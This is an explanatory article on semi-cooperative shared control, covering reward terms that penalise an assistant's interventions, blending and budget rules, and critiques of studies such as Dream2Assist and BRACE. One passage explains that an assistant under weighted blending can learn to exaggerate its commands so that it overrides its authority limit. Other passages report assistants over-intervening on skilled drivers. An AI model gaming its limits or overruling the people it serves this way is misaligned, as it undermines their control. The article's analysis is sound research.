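# Semi-cooperative shared control: how an assistant can be rewarded for deferring to a human while still helping

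## Two controllers, one machine: what shared control is and what it trades off

In shared control, a human and an AI system both influence the same machine during the same task. It sits between manual operation and full automation. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025), traces the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Robots in space were then too unreliable to work alone, and signal delays made it hard to steer them directly. "Shared autonomy" appeared in robotics nearly twenty years later and now means much the same thing.

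A racing car in a simulator is a simple example. The driver's steering is a number between −1 (say, full left) and 1 (full right). An AI assistant produces a second number in the same range. The car adds the two, limits the sum to that range, and steers by the result. If the driver steers −0.6 and the assistant adds 0.2, the car steers −0.4, a gentler left. Throttle and brake work the same way. DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) built this arrangement for their assistant Dream2Assist in *Dreaming to Assist*, though they tested it with programs that simulate human drivers.

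An assistant that drives better than the human could cancel most of the human's inputs, and lap times might well improve. It could also add nothing to those inputs for the whole race, leaving the human exactly as fast as before. Most of the design problem in shared control is choosing a policy between these two, which means deciding what should make a capable assistant hold back, and when.

### States, actions and rewards

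The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the car's position, speed and heading, the slip of its tyres, and the edges of the track ahead. An *action* is what a player does in that state, here a steering and throttle command. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the program receives a *reward*, a single number that might be negative for a collision and positive for reaching the finish.

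The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. DeCastro and colleagues set γ to 0.997 with time steps of a tenth of a second, so a reward 23 seconds away counts about half as much as one now. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The designer therefore specifies what the program should achieve but not how, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as the central idea of the field. The wording of the reward matters so much because it is the program's only information about what the designer intended.

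With one learner, this set-up is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. With two learners it becomes a *Markov game*, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule, a reward function for each player and a discount factor. At each step, the human takes action h and the assistant takes action a in state x. The state then changes to x′ with probability P(x′ | x, h, a), and the human receives reward R_H(x, h, a) while the assistant receives R_A(x, h, a). Each player's return depends on both policies, so the best way to assist a cautious driver may be a poor way to assist a bold one, and a driver who changes habits changes the problem that the assistant learned to solve.

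Shared control differs from most Markov games in that the car responds only to the combined command, u, so its motion is the same whoever turned the wheel. The assistant's reward, R_A, can still depend separately on its own input, a, which lets a designer penalize the assistant for its contribution to u.

The assistant can observe how the driver steers, but not whether the driver means to overtake the car ahead or stay behind it. What this particular driver wants beyond the task itself is called the *human objective*. DeCastro and colleagues therefore use a partially observable version of the two-player problem, in which players see only part of what matters.

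### How much of the reward the two players share

Split each player's reward into a common part and a private part:

R_H = R_task + R_own
R_A = R_task + R_extra

The *task reward*, R_task, covers the goals both players share, such as finishing without a crash. If their private rewards are zero or identical, the players have the same total reward and the setting is *fully cooperative*. If there is no task reward, the setting is *non-cooperative*; in the extreme case, one player gains exactly what the other loses, as in chess. *Semi-cooperative* settings have a task reward and at least one private reward that the other player does not share. Du and colleagues would classify them as "mixed-motive" games, a broader class that also includes games between players whose goals barely overlap.

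"Semi-cooperative" has another meaning in traffic research. In *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow*, Buckman, Karaman and Rus (2023) simulated separate cars whose drivers each maximise the sum of their own reward times cos θ and a neighbour's reward times sin θ. A driver with θ = 0 is an egoist, while one with θ = 45° gives both rewards equal weight. These drivers may slow down or change lanes for one another, but each controls only their own car. In semi-cooperative shared control, two players control the same machine, and one of them is there to help the other.

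### Three ways to combine two commands

Adding is only one way to turn h and a into u. The main alternatives are a weighted average, with a weight s between 0 and 1 on the assistant's command, and outright replacement. The rules give quite different results from the same inputs:

| Rule | Command the car receives | h = −0.6, a = 0.2 | h = −0.6, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a correction | u = h + a | −0.4 | −0.6 |
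| Weighted average, s = 0.5 | u = (1 − s)h + sa | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Replacement | u = a | 0.2 | 0 |

The important difference is in the last column. Under addition, an assistant that outputs zero leaves the driver's steering unchanged. Under a weighted average, zero is a command to go straight, which halves the driver's steering. To leave the driver alone there, the assistant must either copy the driver's command or have its weight set to zero. Penalizing large values of a would therefore encourage the assistant to hold back under addition but to interfere under a weighted average.

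*Intervention* is any change the assistant makes to what the human's input alone would have done, measured as u − h. This difference equals a under addition (as long as nothing hits the limits), s(a − h) under averaging, and a − h under replacement. Researchers can measure its size or count how often it differs from zero, and the two methods can give different results. A hundred nudges of 0.01 have the same total size as a single shove of 1, but they count as 100 interventions instead of one.

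According to *SAPS* (2026), Dragan and Srinivasa formalized averaging as "policy blending", in which an arbitration function sets how much each side contributes. Much of the later work concerns how to choose s. Many systems raise it as they become more confident about the human's goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) does this too, but caps s at 0.8 so that the human always keeps some control. That control can be slight. If both commands run from −1 to 1 and the two sides pull fully in opposite directions, the machine still goes the assistant's way at 0.6 when s is at the cap, whereas plain addition would give zero. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), participants could set the weight themselves at any point in the task. The blending there affects only the direction of a robot arm's motion. The joystick controls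 the arm's speed until it is very near its goal, so until then a user can stop it by letting go.

Another approach sets the weight by how well the driver and the controller agree. Hu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles*, multiply the driver's steering by the controller's and sum the product over a short recent window. The total is positive if the two steer the same way, which raises s above 0.5, and negative if they steer in opposite directions, which lowers s. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) has a similar term for a robot, whose weight drops as its command diverges from the human's. The rule keeps the human and the assistant from steering against each other, but it also gives the assistant the least control when they disagree, including when the driver is making a mistake. Hu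 and colleagues tested their version only in simulation, with a mathematical model as the driver.

The assistant can replace the person for only part of a task. The two can take turns, which engineers call traded control, or the assistant can control one part of the job, such as a gripper's angle, and leave the rest to the person.

### A weight on actions is not a weight in the reward

The weight s determines who steers while the car is driving, whatever the assistant has learned. A weight in the reward applies during training and shapes which commands the assistant will produce. The notation can be confusing because α often stands for the first kind of weight, while DeCastro and colleagues use it for the second.

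Limiting the assistant's authority and penalising its interventions are poor substitutes for each other. Suppose an assistant is trained only for lap time, with s = 0.5. If the driver steers −0.6 and the assistant's policy favours a final command of 0.1, the assistant can output 0.8, since half of −0.6 plus half of 0.8 is 0.1. Training will produce this exaggeration without anyone intending it, because it raises the return. Lowering s to 0.2 does constrain the assistant, but only because the command it would then need, 2.9, lies far outside its range. An assistant with full authority and a heavy penalty for every intervention, by contrast, could take over at any moment but will rarely do so.

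Hu and colleagues use both kinds of weight in one car. The first, s, divides authority between the driver and the controller. The second is in the controller's cost function, which weighs deviation from the desired path against steering effort. This second weight makes the controller steer gently but doesn't make it defer, because the cost function has no term for departing from what the driver does. They design the controller independently of the driver, so it learns neither to accommodate the driver nor to exaggerate.

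### Deference, helpfulness and intervention

*Deference* means letting the human's input decide what happens, even when the assistant would act differently. An assistant that does not intervene because it agrees with the human is not deferring, so a low count of interventions may show only that the two rarely disagreed. *Helpfulness* is how much the assistant improves the human's performance by the human's own objective. In the game, this is the human's expected return with assistance minus the expected return without it.

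An assistant that never acts scores perfectly on deference and makes no interventions, but its helpfulness is zero. An assistant that ignores the human and drives by itself shows no deference, and its helpfulness could take any value. It may be very helpful to a driver who wants to overtake and keeps failing. If the driver wants to stay behind the leader, though, overtaking skilfully still makes things worse, even if the task reward goes up.

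Some drivers want to pass but fail, and others don't want to pass. DeCastro and colleagues put 48 people in a racing simulator. Participants reported trying to pass the other car in 89% of trials but passed cleanly in only 70%. An assistant that never intervened would not have prevented those failures. One that always tried to pass would have overruled drivers in the 11% of trials when they were not trying to.

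An assistant can also intervene and still let the human's input decide the outcome. In some cars, the assistant applies torque to the steering wheel, which the driver can feel and resist. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, classifies these interactions by whose torque acts in the direction the car is moving. In one of the resulting states, the assistant pushes against the driver, but the car still goes the driver's way. When the assistant's torque prevails, Wada notes, it is hard to tell from the measurements whether the driver is going along with it or fighting it.

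These trade-offs also arise outside racing. Hagenow and colleagues mention only a few commercial uses, including semi-autonomous driving and car assembly. They also sorted 195 research papers from 2020 to 2024 by application. The largest group, with 49 papers, was assistive robots for people with disabilities and similar needs, followed by general manipulation (picking up and placing objects, often by remote control) with 46 and medical robots with 35. A surgical system may guide a needle along a safe path while the surgeon moves it, and software may align a robot arm's grip while a remote operator steers the arm. Evidence about the people involved is more limited than those totals suggest, because 41 of the papers had fewer than two participants and the median among studies with more than two was ten.

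Researchers have proposed four mechanisms that could make an assistant defer. The first is a penalty for intervening, so that the assistant gains by acting only when the benefit exceeds the penalty. Dream2Assist uses this approach and also rewards the assistant for serving the objective it infers. The second is a limit on acting, such as a budget of interventions or a safety filter, which holds however much reward the assistant would gain by crossing it. The third is uncertainty about the human's goal. In an assistance game, the assistant shares the human's entire reward but does not know what it is, so it has reason to treat the human's choices as evidence. The fourth is a reward for keeping the human's options open, which does not require the assistant to guess which option the human will take.

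## The semi-cooperative reward: share the task, charge the assistant for acting, reward it for serving the human's aim

DeCastro and colleagues use the phrase "semi-cooperative shared control" in Appendix A of the Dream2Assist paper, where they define their two-player problem. The human and the assistant receive the same driving rewards. The human's reward also includes a term for a personal objective. The assistant's reward includes additional terms that reduce its contribution relative to the human's and align it with what the human wants.

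Removing terms from the reward shows why each is included. An assistant rewarded only for the task may learn to hold every driver back, even those who want to overtake, because overtaking brings cars close together. Adding a penalty for acting would make it hold them back less often, but only to avoid the penalty. An assistant rewarded only for serving the driver's objective would help a driver overtake, but it might do so by driving the car itself. With all the terms in place, an action must still be worth its penalty, but its value now depends partly on what the driver wants.

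The design also means engineers don't have to list in advance the situations that call for help. Training can find the moments when a small intervention has a large effect, such as easing off the throttle well before a bend, when a correction in the bend itself would come too late. The driver never has to explain anything, which matters because there is no time to talk during a race.

### The rewards, term by term

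The task reward has three parts:

r_task = r_collision + r_bounds + r_finish

The collision term penalises hitting something, the bounds term penalises driving too far off the track, and the finish term rewards finishing. An assistant with these rewards and the intervention penalty would be what DeCastro and colleagues call a "racing guardian", which keeps the car safe and on the track without favouring any driver's objective.

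The human's reward adds a term for the objective, y:

R_H = r_task + r_y

DeCastro and colleagues wrote four versions of r_y, in two opposed pairs: passing the rival or staying behind it, and keeping to its left or its right. For a passing driver, r_y is ten times the change in the gap since the last step, where the gap is the driver's position along the track minus the rival's. Without discounting, these rewards add up to ten points for every metre the driver gains on the rival over the run.

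Reversing the sign would let a stay-behind driver collect reward by driving backwards. The stay-behind reward instead gives one point per metre of progress and, within 50 metres of the rival, subtracts two points per metre gained on it. Each extra metre forward inside that zone therefore reduces the total by one point, so the driver does best about 50 metres behind the rival, moving at the rival's speed.

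The assistant's reward has four terms. In words and symbols, with h for the human's command and a for the assistant's:

R_A = r_task − ‖a‖ + α_r · r̂*(ŷ) + α_a · (closeness of h + a to a*(ŷ))

The *intervention penalty*, −‖a‖, subtracts the size of the assistant's command, which is the square root of steering squared plus throttle squared. Each ranges from −1 to 1, so the penalty is at most about 1.41 per step. The symbol ŷ stands for the objective the assistant currently infers, and the asterisk marks an expert, a fully trained simulated driver pursuing that objective. The term r̂*(ŷ) is the reward the expert's predictive model forecasts for the present situation and action, and a*(ŷ) is the command the expert would give. These two terms, weighted by α_r and α_a, form the *alignment term*. DeCastro and colleagues obtained their main results with α_r = 1 and α_a = 0, so the assistant received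 no reward for imitating the expert's commands.

The published equation is probably missing a minus sign. Its last term adds α_a times the distance between the combined command and the expert's, so a positive α_a would reward the assistant for moving the car away from what the expert would do. The accompanying text describes the opposite, a reward for bringing the driver closer to the expert.

The other peculiarity, which affects the main results, is that the assistant's reward may count the task twice. Each expert trained on the full human reward, r_task + r_y, and its model learned to predict that total. DeCastro and colleagues mention no step that subtracts the task reward. If there is no such step, the assistant with α_r = 1 receives roughly 2·r_task + r_y − ‖a‖. Relative to an overtake, a crash then counts twice as much for the assistant as for the driver. This makes the assistant more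 cautious than the driver it serves, which may be reasonable for a guardian.

How strongly the penalty for acting restrains the assistant depends on the scale of the other reward terms. Adding an alignment term that gives reward at every step creates many more occasions when the assistant gains more from acting than it loses to the penalty.

### What the penalty does in a single step

Suppose the driver steers −0.6 and the expert for the inferred objective would steer −0.1. The gap, e, is 0.5. Let the assistant choose its correction, a, to maximise

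−(e − a)² − λ|a|

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Starting from a = 0, a tiny push towards the target improves the first term at a rate of 2|e| and costs λ. If 2|e| is no greater than λ, no push pays for itself and the assistant does nothing. If 2|e| is greater, the assistant keeps pushing until the remaining gap has shrunk to λ/2, where the next bit of improvement is worth exactly what it costs. So:

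- a = 0 when |e| ≤ λ/2
- a = e shortened by λ/2 otherwise

With λ = 0.2, the assistant corrects a gap of 0.5 by 0.4, and the car steers −0.2. The assistant leaves a gap of 0.05 uncorrected.

With a squared penalty, by contrast, maximising −(e − a)² − λa² gives a = e/(1 + λ), which is zero only when the gap e is zero. A very small intervention incurs almost no penalty, so the assistant always intervenes at least slightly when there is a gap.

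| Gap e | Correction, penalty on size (λ = 0.2) | Correction, penalty on squared size (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.417 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.833 |

The squared penalty produces the larger correction when the gap is below 0.6 and the smaller one when it is above 0.6. An assistant trained with it would correct minor errors too much and hold back somewhat when the driver was badly wrong, which is close to the opposite of what most drivers would want.

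With steering and throttle together, the penalty on size shortens the whole correction and leaves its direction alone. A gap of 0.3 in steering and 0.4 in throttle has length 0.5, so the correction has length 0.4, or 0.24 and 0.32. Both controls also drop to zero together when the gap is short enough. DeCastro and colleagues chose this form for that reason. Summed over a run, it favours spells of help with nothing in between over a constant light touch. (A fixed charge for each override, whatever its size, would do something different again: the assistant would make either the full correction or none.)

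The real assistant takes the rest of the run into account instead of maximising a one-step formula, but the same condition for acting at all still applies. A first small push must raise the expected return by more than the penalty subtracts. A learned policy that samples its commands randomly around an average will also rarely output exactly zero.

The example also shows the limits of this kind of deference. The assistant leaves the driver alone when they nearly agree, but a driver who deliberately takes a line 0.3 away from the expert's gets the same correction of 0.2 as one who strayed there by mistake. The penalty doesn't distinguish a choice from an error, so the alignment term has to, and it can do so only to the extent that the designers' list of objectives includes the one behind the driver's choice.

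### Training with frozen drivers

An assistant needs thousands of runs with a driver, far more than people would sit through, so Dream2Assist learned with simulated drivers. DeCastro and colleagues first trained drivers for each objective by reinforcement learning, saving copies along the way. The early copies drive badly, later ones passably, and the final copy is the expert. They then trained the assistant alongside these saved drivers, which no longer learned. For each run, they drew an objective, a saved driver with that objective, and a rival. The rivals were recordings of real people's driving, which replay the same path whatever the other car does.

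This method is *fictitious co-play*, which Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021 to train a partner for humans without human data. The assistant trains with partners of many skill levels, so it cannot settle into habits that suit only one of them. DeCastro and colleagues added the labelled objectives. Without them, the assistant might learn a compromise that is tolerable for every partner, but a compromise between passing and staying behind is of little use on a race track.

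The training method uses half-trained networks as weak drivers to stand in for human error, which assumes that they make similar mistakes to humans. This is a large assumption, because novice human drivers may not brake too late in the same places or recover from a slide in the same way, and the method does not test whether they do.

The assistant learns through a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next so that a policy can practise on imagined continuations (hence the "dreaming" in the name). The model compresses the assistant's observations into an internal state, carries that state forward in time, and uses it to predict the next observations, the reward and whether the run will continue. DeCastro and colleagues took this structure from an existing system, Dreamer, and added an output that predicts the driver's objective. They trained this output on labels, which were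 available without extra work in simulation because the designers gave each driver its objective. The imagined continuations last 15 steps, or a second and a half, and a separate estimate of long-run value accounts for rewards after that.

The assistant infers the driver's objective from the motion of a car that it is helping to steer. DeCastro and colleagues argue that the inference should still reflect the driver, because the penalty keeps the assistant's share of the motion small and the alignment term pulls the car towards the behaviour of the inferred expert. But that pull could also reinforce a mistake. If the assistant wrongly infers that a driver wants to stay behind and slows the car, the slower motion makes the wrong inference look correct. The assistant also observes the driver's commands separately, which should help it notice the mistake.

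### How much it helped the simulated drivers

DeCastro and colleagues tested the assistant on a 370-metre straight and a 960-metre section with hairpin bends and hills, both in a simulation of Thunderhill Raceway in California. They compared it with a plain Dreamer assistant, which infers no objective and receives no reward for serving one. The figures below are for the hairpin section and show the change from the same drivers' performance without help, averaged over five imperfect drivers for each objective. The spreads are standard deviations.

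| Driver and assistant | Progress (m) | Return by driver's objective | Collisions | Size of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, Dream2Assist | +71.8 ± 43.9 | −1.2 ± 3.3 | −0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Pass, Dreamer | −11.3 ± 13.6 | +0.5 ± 2.9 | −0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Stay, Dream2Assist | +60.5 ± 49.7 | +0.8 ± 0.4 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.0 |
| Stay, Dreamer | −21.1 ± 68.6 | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |

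The progress column is the best evidence for the design. The assistant that inferred intent helped both groups of drivers, despite their opposite aims, get further round the track, by some 6 to 7% of the section's length. The assistant without intent inference set both groups back on average. It tended to keep the car behind the rival to avoid collisions, much as one would expect from a task reward alone. A third assistant, which learned by imitating recorded human driving, did worse still and reduced the progress of drivers who wanted to stay behind by 217 metres.

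The results are less favourable when judged by the driver's own objective. Helpfulness, measured by the driver's return, was slightly negative for passing drivers on the hairpin, with a spread nearly three times its size. Across both stretches and all four objectives, Dream2Assist raised the average return in four cases and lowered it in four. The worst result was −2.8 ± 2.4, for the driver who prefers the rival's right-hand side on the straight. Progress can improve while return falls because runs end at a crash. A passing driver who crashes early stops losing ground to the rival, while one whom the assistant keeps on the road may keep losing ground until the finish. This would explain the figures, but DeCastro and colleagues do not test it.

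The comparison with plain Dreamer also mixes two differences. Dream2Assist had more information about what the driver wanted, and it intervened about four times as much, so some of its advantage may come from helping more rather than from helping in the right direction. Separating the two would require a plain Dreamer assistant with a penalty light enough for it to intervene as much, or a Dream2Assist with a heavier penalty. The experiments include neither. They also include no version without the penalty, so they do not show what the penalty contributed. The paper reports the average size of the interventions but not the share of the time they stayed close to zero, which this form of penalty should increase.

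On the straight, drivers who wanted to stay behind gained 57.8 ± 36.4 metres, almost as much as on the hairpin section. The gains for the other objectives nearly disappeared, because there is little to correct on a straight road. Drivers who wanted to pass gained 6.0 ± 9.1. Drivers who kept to the left gained 5.0 ± 5.0, less than half of what they gained with plain Dreamer.

The results for skilled drivers count most against the design. DeCastro and colleagues also paired the assistant with six near-perfect drivers for each objective. On the hairpin, those who wanted to pass got less far, drove more slowly, collided more and earned less reward with help than without it. Those who wanted to stay behind improved marginally on everything except collisions. A penalty for acting should make the assistant intervene less here, because a near-expert driver needs little correction. Evidently the penalty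 was too weak, or the assistant misjudged how much it could add. Plain Dreamer, which hardly intervenes, suited skilled drivers better.

### Changing the alignment term

DeCastro and colleagues also varied the two alignment weights. With both set to 1, the assistant was rewarded both for the expert's predicted reward and for matching the expert's commands, and progress on the hairpin fell to +25.2 ± 11.0 metres for passing drivers and +24.3 ± 66.6 metres for those staying behind. With the command-matching reward alone, progress fell further, to −79.0 ± 53.2 and −281.9 ± 68.7 metres respectively. They attribute this to the steady reward for progress that is included in the expert's predicted reward but absent from its commands.

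The poor results may simply come from a sign error. If the code used the plus sign in the printed equation, it rewarded the assistant for departing from the expert's commands, which would be expected to produce results like these. Without the code, it is hard to know whether the experiment tested closeness to the expert or distance from it. This doubt does not affect the main results, which were obtained with that term set to zero.

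### Recognising the objective is not enough

The assistant was very good at recognising its training partners. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases of a class a program finds with how often its identifications are correct, was 0.99 for pass or stay on the hairpin and between 0.95 and 1.00 in the other settings. These scores come from the training set, where the drivers' objectives were designed to differ sharply.

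To test whether recognition alone explained the benefit, DeCastro and colleagues built an assistant without the recurrent world model. It received the last 16 frames of observations, about a second and a half, and trained with the same rewards and the same drivers. It classified the objective with an F1 score of 98%, as well as Dream2Assist did in training, but it regularly steered drivers off the track, so accurate recognition was not enough to make it helpful. DeCastro and colleagues suggest that it never learned to anticipate reward, because the same manoeuvre earns opposite rewards under the two objectives and, unlike Dream2Assist, it was not trained to predict reward.

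Real drivers also change their minds, as when a driver follows for half a lap and then sees an opening. The simulated drivers kept one objective per run, so DeCastro and colleagues imitated this by swapping the driver at a random moment for one of similar skill with the opposite objective. They ran 50 such episodes in each direction. In the two pairings for which they plot accuracy over time, the assistant identified the objective more than 90% of the time before the switch. Accuracy then dropped sharply and recovered to about 90% within 4 to 8 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second covers 120 to 240 metres in that time, up to a quarter of the hairpin section, and the assistant may be helping with the wrong manoeuvre. With weak drivers, who needed a lot of help after such an abrupt swap, the assistant still did better than plain Dreamer.

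### What the tests with people cover

The 48 people in the Dream2Assist study drove without assistance, and DeCastro and colleagues used data on how they raced to choose objectives for the simulated drivers. Nearly half of the trials included a collision and 8% included a spin, so there was plenty of room for help. The data support some of the chosen objectives better than others. Only 6 of the 48 people showed a statistically significant preference for passing on one side, and at the usual 5% threshold two or three would do so by chance. Passing on the left or the right is a clean test of whether an assistant can tell two aims apart, but few of these drivers seem to have had either aim.

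DeCastro and colleagues acknowledge two limitations: they did not test the assistant with people, and it depends on experts. The assistant needs a fully trained expert for every objective it might infer, access to that expert's predicted rewards, and correct labels during training. Experts and labels are easy to get in a simulator, but neither exists for a person whose aim nobody anticipated.

They planned a study with human drivers, but no published experiment appears to have tested this reward with people driving. The project page by DeCastro and colleagues also covers only simulated drivers. Later work from overlapping teams used other methods. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) put 50 people on the same simulated track with an assistant, but it blended commands at fixed weights and was meant to teach. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive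 You Off the Track*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes 2025 work by researchers at Princeton and the Toyota Research Institute, who built a safety filter for assisted racing.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer, each using part of the design. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant for a remote-controlled robot arm with a task reward and the same unsquared penalty on the size of its corrections. They set the penalty's weight at 0.1 and the reward for success at 30, so the assistant could make full-size corrections for 300 steps before the penalty equaled the reward for one success. Their assistant adds a small correction to the person's command without inferring a goal, on the assumption that the command already expresses the person's intent.

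Sixteen people then used the assistant on a real robot. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Success rates rose on all three tasks, by up to 30% for nut threading, and participants reported less workload. This is good evidence that a penalized assistant can still help when its partners are real people rather than simulated ones. The study doesn't provide evidence about alignment, because the participants and the assistant had the same goal. The instructions also told participants to make coarse motions and leave the fine ones to the assistant, which decided in advance much of what a deferring assistant would otherwise have to work out.

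Sha and colleagues built their simulated human from less than five minutes of real operation, by replaying recorded commands from similar situations, whereas Dream2Assist's half-trained drivers use no human recordings. On simulated nut threading, where 1 means a finished task, this replay-based operator averaged 0.16 alone and 0.81 with the assistant. They then trained a second assistant with the same reward but a different simulated operator, a network that had learned to imitate the same kind of recordings. Paired with the replay-based operator, the second assistant scored 0.02, worse than no help, so the choice of training partner determined whether the assistant was useful. Skilled partners were a problem here too, though a milder one. On peg insertion, a near-optimal simulated operator's score fell from 0.99 to 0.93 when the assistant joined in.

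The other experiment combines a penalty with inference of the goal. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026), an assistant called BRACE averages the user's command with an expert program's and chooses the expert's weight, s. Its reward subtracts 1.5 times s squared, so the penalty depends on how much authority the assistant takes, not on how much it changes the user's command. When user and expert agree, a high s is penalized even though it changes nothing. When they disagree widely, even a low s, with its small penalty, can move the machine far from what the user asked for. Another term rewards a high s near the likely target, so the reward encourages taking over at some moments and discourages it at others.

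Farhadi and colleagues also trained BRACE without the penalty, a comparison that the Dream2Assist study lacks, and found that the assistant helped too much and its final performance dropped. They tested the complete version with 12 people, who moved a cursor to one of several targets among obstacles. Success rose from 72.1% without help to 98.3%, and the average time fell from 8.44 to 3.30 seconds. Like Dream2Assist, BRACE depends on an expert, but its success fell only to about 90% with an expert that performed markedly worse on its own. The goals in this experiment were places on a screen, which a cursor's direction reveals fairly quickly, and every participant wanted to reach the target. A few still preferred to move the cursor without help, and no term in the reward represents that preference.

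## Limits on when the assistant may act: budgets, thresholds and safety filters

A user cannot tell from the weight on an intervention penalty how often the assistant will override their commands. The weight's effect also depends on the scale of the task reward. If a designer multiplies every task reward by ten and leaves the penalty alone, the assistant will intervene as if the penalty had dropped to a tenth. A rule such as "override me in at most one step out of ten" sets the same limit at any reward scale. Users can understand it, and anyone can check whether the assistant follows it.

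Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits over fixed penalties in machine learning generally. A penalty's coefficient sets how much performance the system should trade for meeting a requirement more closely, but it doesn't directly set the level the system reaches. In one example, a designer who wants to remove half of a neural network's parameters has to train it seven times to find a coefficient that removes about half. A designer can also relax a requirement by lowering its coefficient, which looks like routine tuning, whereas everyone can see a change to a stated limit.

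Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, and they accept penalties for softer preferences. Not hitting the wall is clearly a requirement, but a driver's wish to be left alone could be a requirement or a preference. Researchers in shared control have tried treating each of these two goals as the requirement.

### Discarding actions that are too bad

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit how bad a command the assistant will accept from the human. Their assistant learns a value Q for each possible action, which is the return it expects from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. It keeps an action only if

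Q(action) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (Q(best) − Q(worst))

and then executes whichever remaining action is closest to the human's. With a tolerance of 0, only the best action survives, and the human's input serves merely as a clue to the goal. With a tolerance of 1, every action survives and the human's always goes through. Multiplying all the rewards by ten, or adding a constant to every value, changes nothing.

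The tolerance still depends on how bad the worst available action is, which a user cannot see, so one disastrous option makes the assistant more tolerant of all the others. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the human's 6 and the worst 0. With a tolerance of 0.3, the assistant allows only actions worth at least 7, so it overrides the human. Now suppose the worst action is worth −90 instead. Relative to that, the best action scores 100 and the human's 96, well above the threshold of 70, so the assistant allows the human's action. The human's action is 4 points worse than the best one in both cases.

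Reddy and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant could not see the flags, so it had to infer where to land from the player's key presses. Twelve people flew 30 landings alone and 30 with help, in a version of the game with sturdier landing legs and at a tolerance of 0.6, which the researchers chose by judgement. All twelve succeeded more often and crashed less often with the assistant. The teams also succeeded more often than the assistant did alone, but they crashed more often than it did because it let some of the players' imperfect commands through.

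Four other people then landed a real quadrotor while pointing its camera at a chosen object. Here the researchers set the tolerance to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. A tolerance of 1 lets every command through, so the experiment supports taking turns more than it supports the threshold.

In tests with simulated users, the best tolerance was 0 for a user who only signalled the direction of the flags and about 0.5 for two users who were slow or erratic. The method makes the tolerance independent of the reward scale, but someone still has to choose a value for each kind of user.

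### Requiring a return and minimising the correction

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, fix the performance that the assistant must achieve and let training find the least intervention that achieves it. Their assistant adds a correction, a, to the human's command, as Dream2Assist does. Its task is to

minimise the average of ‖a‖, subject to J ≥ d

where J is the expected return and d is the level the designer requires. J covers only what is good whatever the human's goal may be, such as not crashing, staying within bounds and flying level.

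To solve this, Schaff and Walter use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that training adjusts along with the policy:

minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: average ‖a‖ + λ(d − J)

While the return is below the required return d, λ rises and the return counts for more. Once the return exceeds d, λ falls and training focuses on making the corrections smaller. Dividing the expression by λ shows that, for a given λ, the assistant maximises J − (1/λ)‖a‖. This has the same form as the semi-cooperative reward, a task reward minus an intervention penalty, with 1/λ as the penalty weight. Any penalty weight therefore implies a required return, which is the return the trained assistant reaches. In Schaff and Walter's method, the designer sets the required return and training finds the weight.

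The assistant was trained with networks that imitated novice players, then tested with 16 people on Lunar Lander. With its help, they landed successfully about 90% of the time. Without further training, it also helped them with a new task, flying to a floating target.

The results were weaker when another 16 people flew a simulated drone to a target. Crashes fell significantly for 11 of them, but success rose significantly for only seven. The assistant often steadied the drone by overriding commands, and time ran out. This follows from the constraint, since level flight raises J and reaching the target does not. In a test with simulated humans, an assistant trained with a slow-reacting drone pilot cut that pilot's crashes from 23% of runs to 1%, but also cut its successes from 68% to 6%. The average reward rose from −24 to −0.3 even though the pilot now rarely succeeded.

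The rule also doesn't limit how much the assistant can intervene. The assistant corrects a weak pilot as much as it needs to reach the required return, even if little of the pilot's own command is left.

### Capping the interventions and maximising the return

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, reverse the problem by maximising the return and capping the number of interventions. They argue that choosing a required return takes a deep understanding of both the task and the user. Their assistant sees the human's action and either passes it on or replaces it, so they count interventions instead of measuring their size, with I = 1 for a replaced action and I = 0 otherwise. They compare three ways of training such an assistant.

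The simplest limit is a fixed penalty λ for each intervention, which makes the reward r − λI, where I is 1 when the assistant intervenes and 0 otherwise. Tan and colleagues illustrate its effect with a simulated walker on a grid, where reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. At a penalty of 3, the assistant intervened only where the walker was about to enter the water. At lower penalties, it also corrected detours.

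The hard budget allows the assistant at most b interventions per run. The assistant observes how many it has left, and each override uses one. When none remain, the human's action always goes through, and any further attempt to intervene reduces the assistant's reward during training.

The adaptive penalty limits the average number of interventions to c:

maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: average of [total r + λ(c − total I)]

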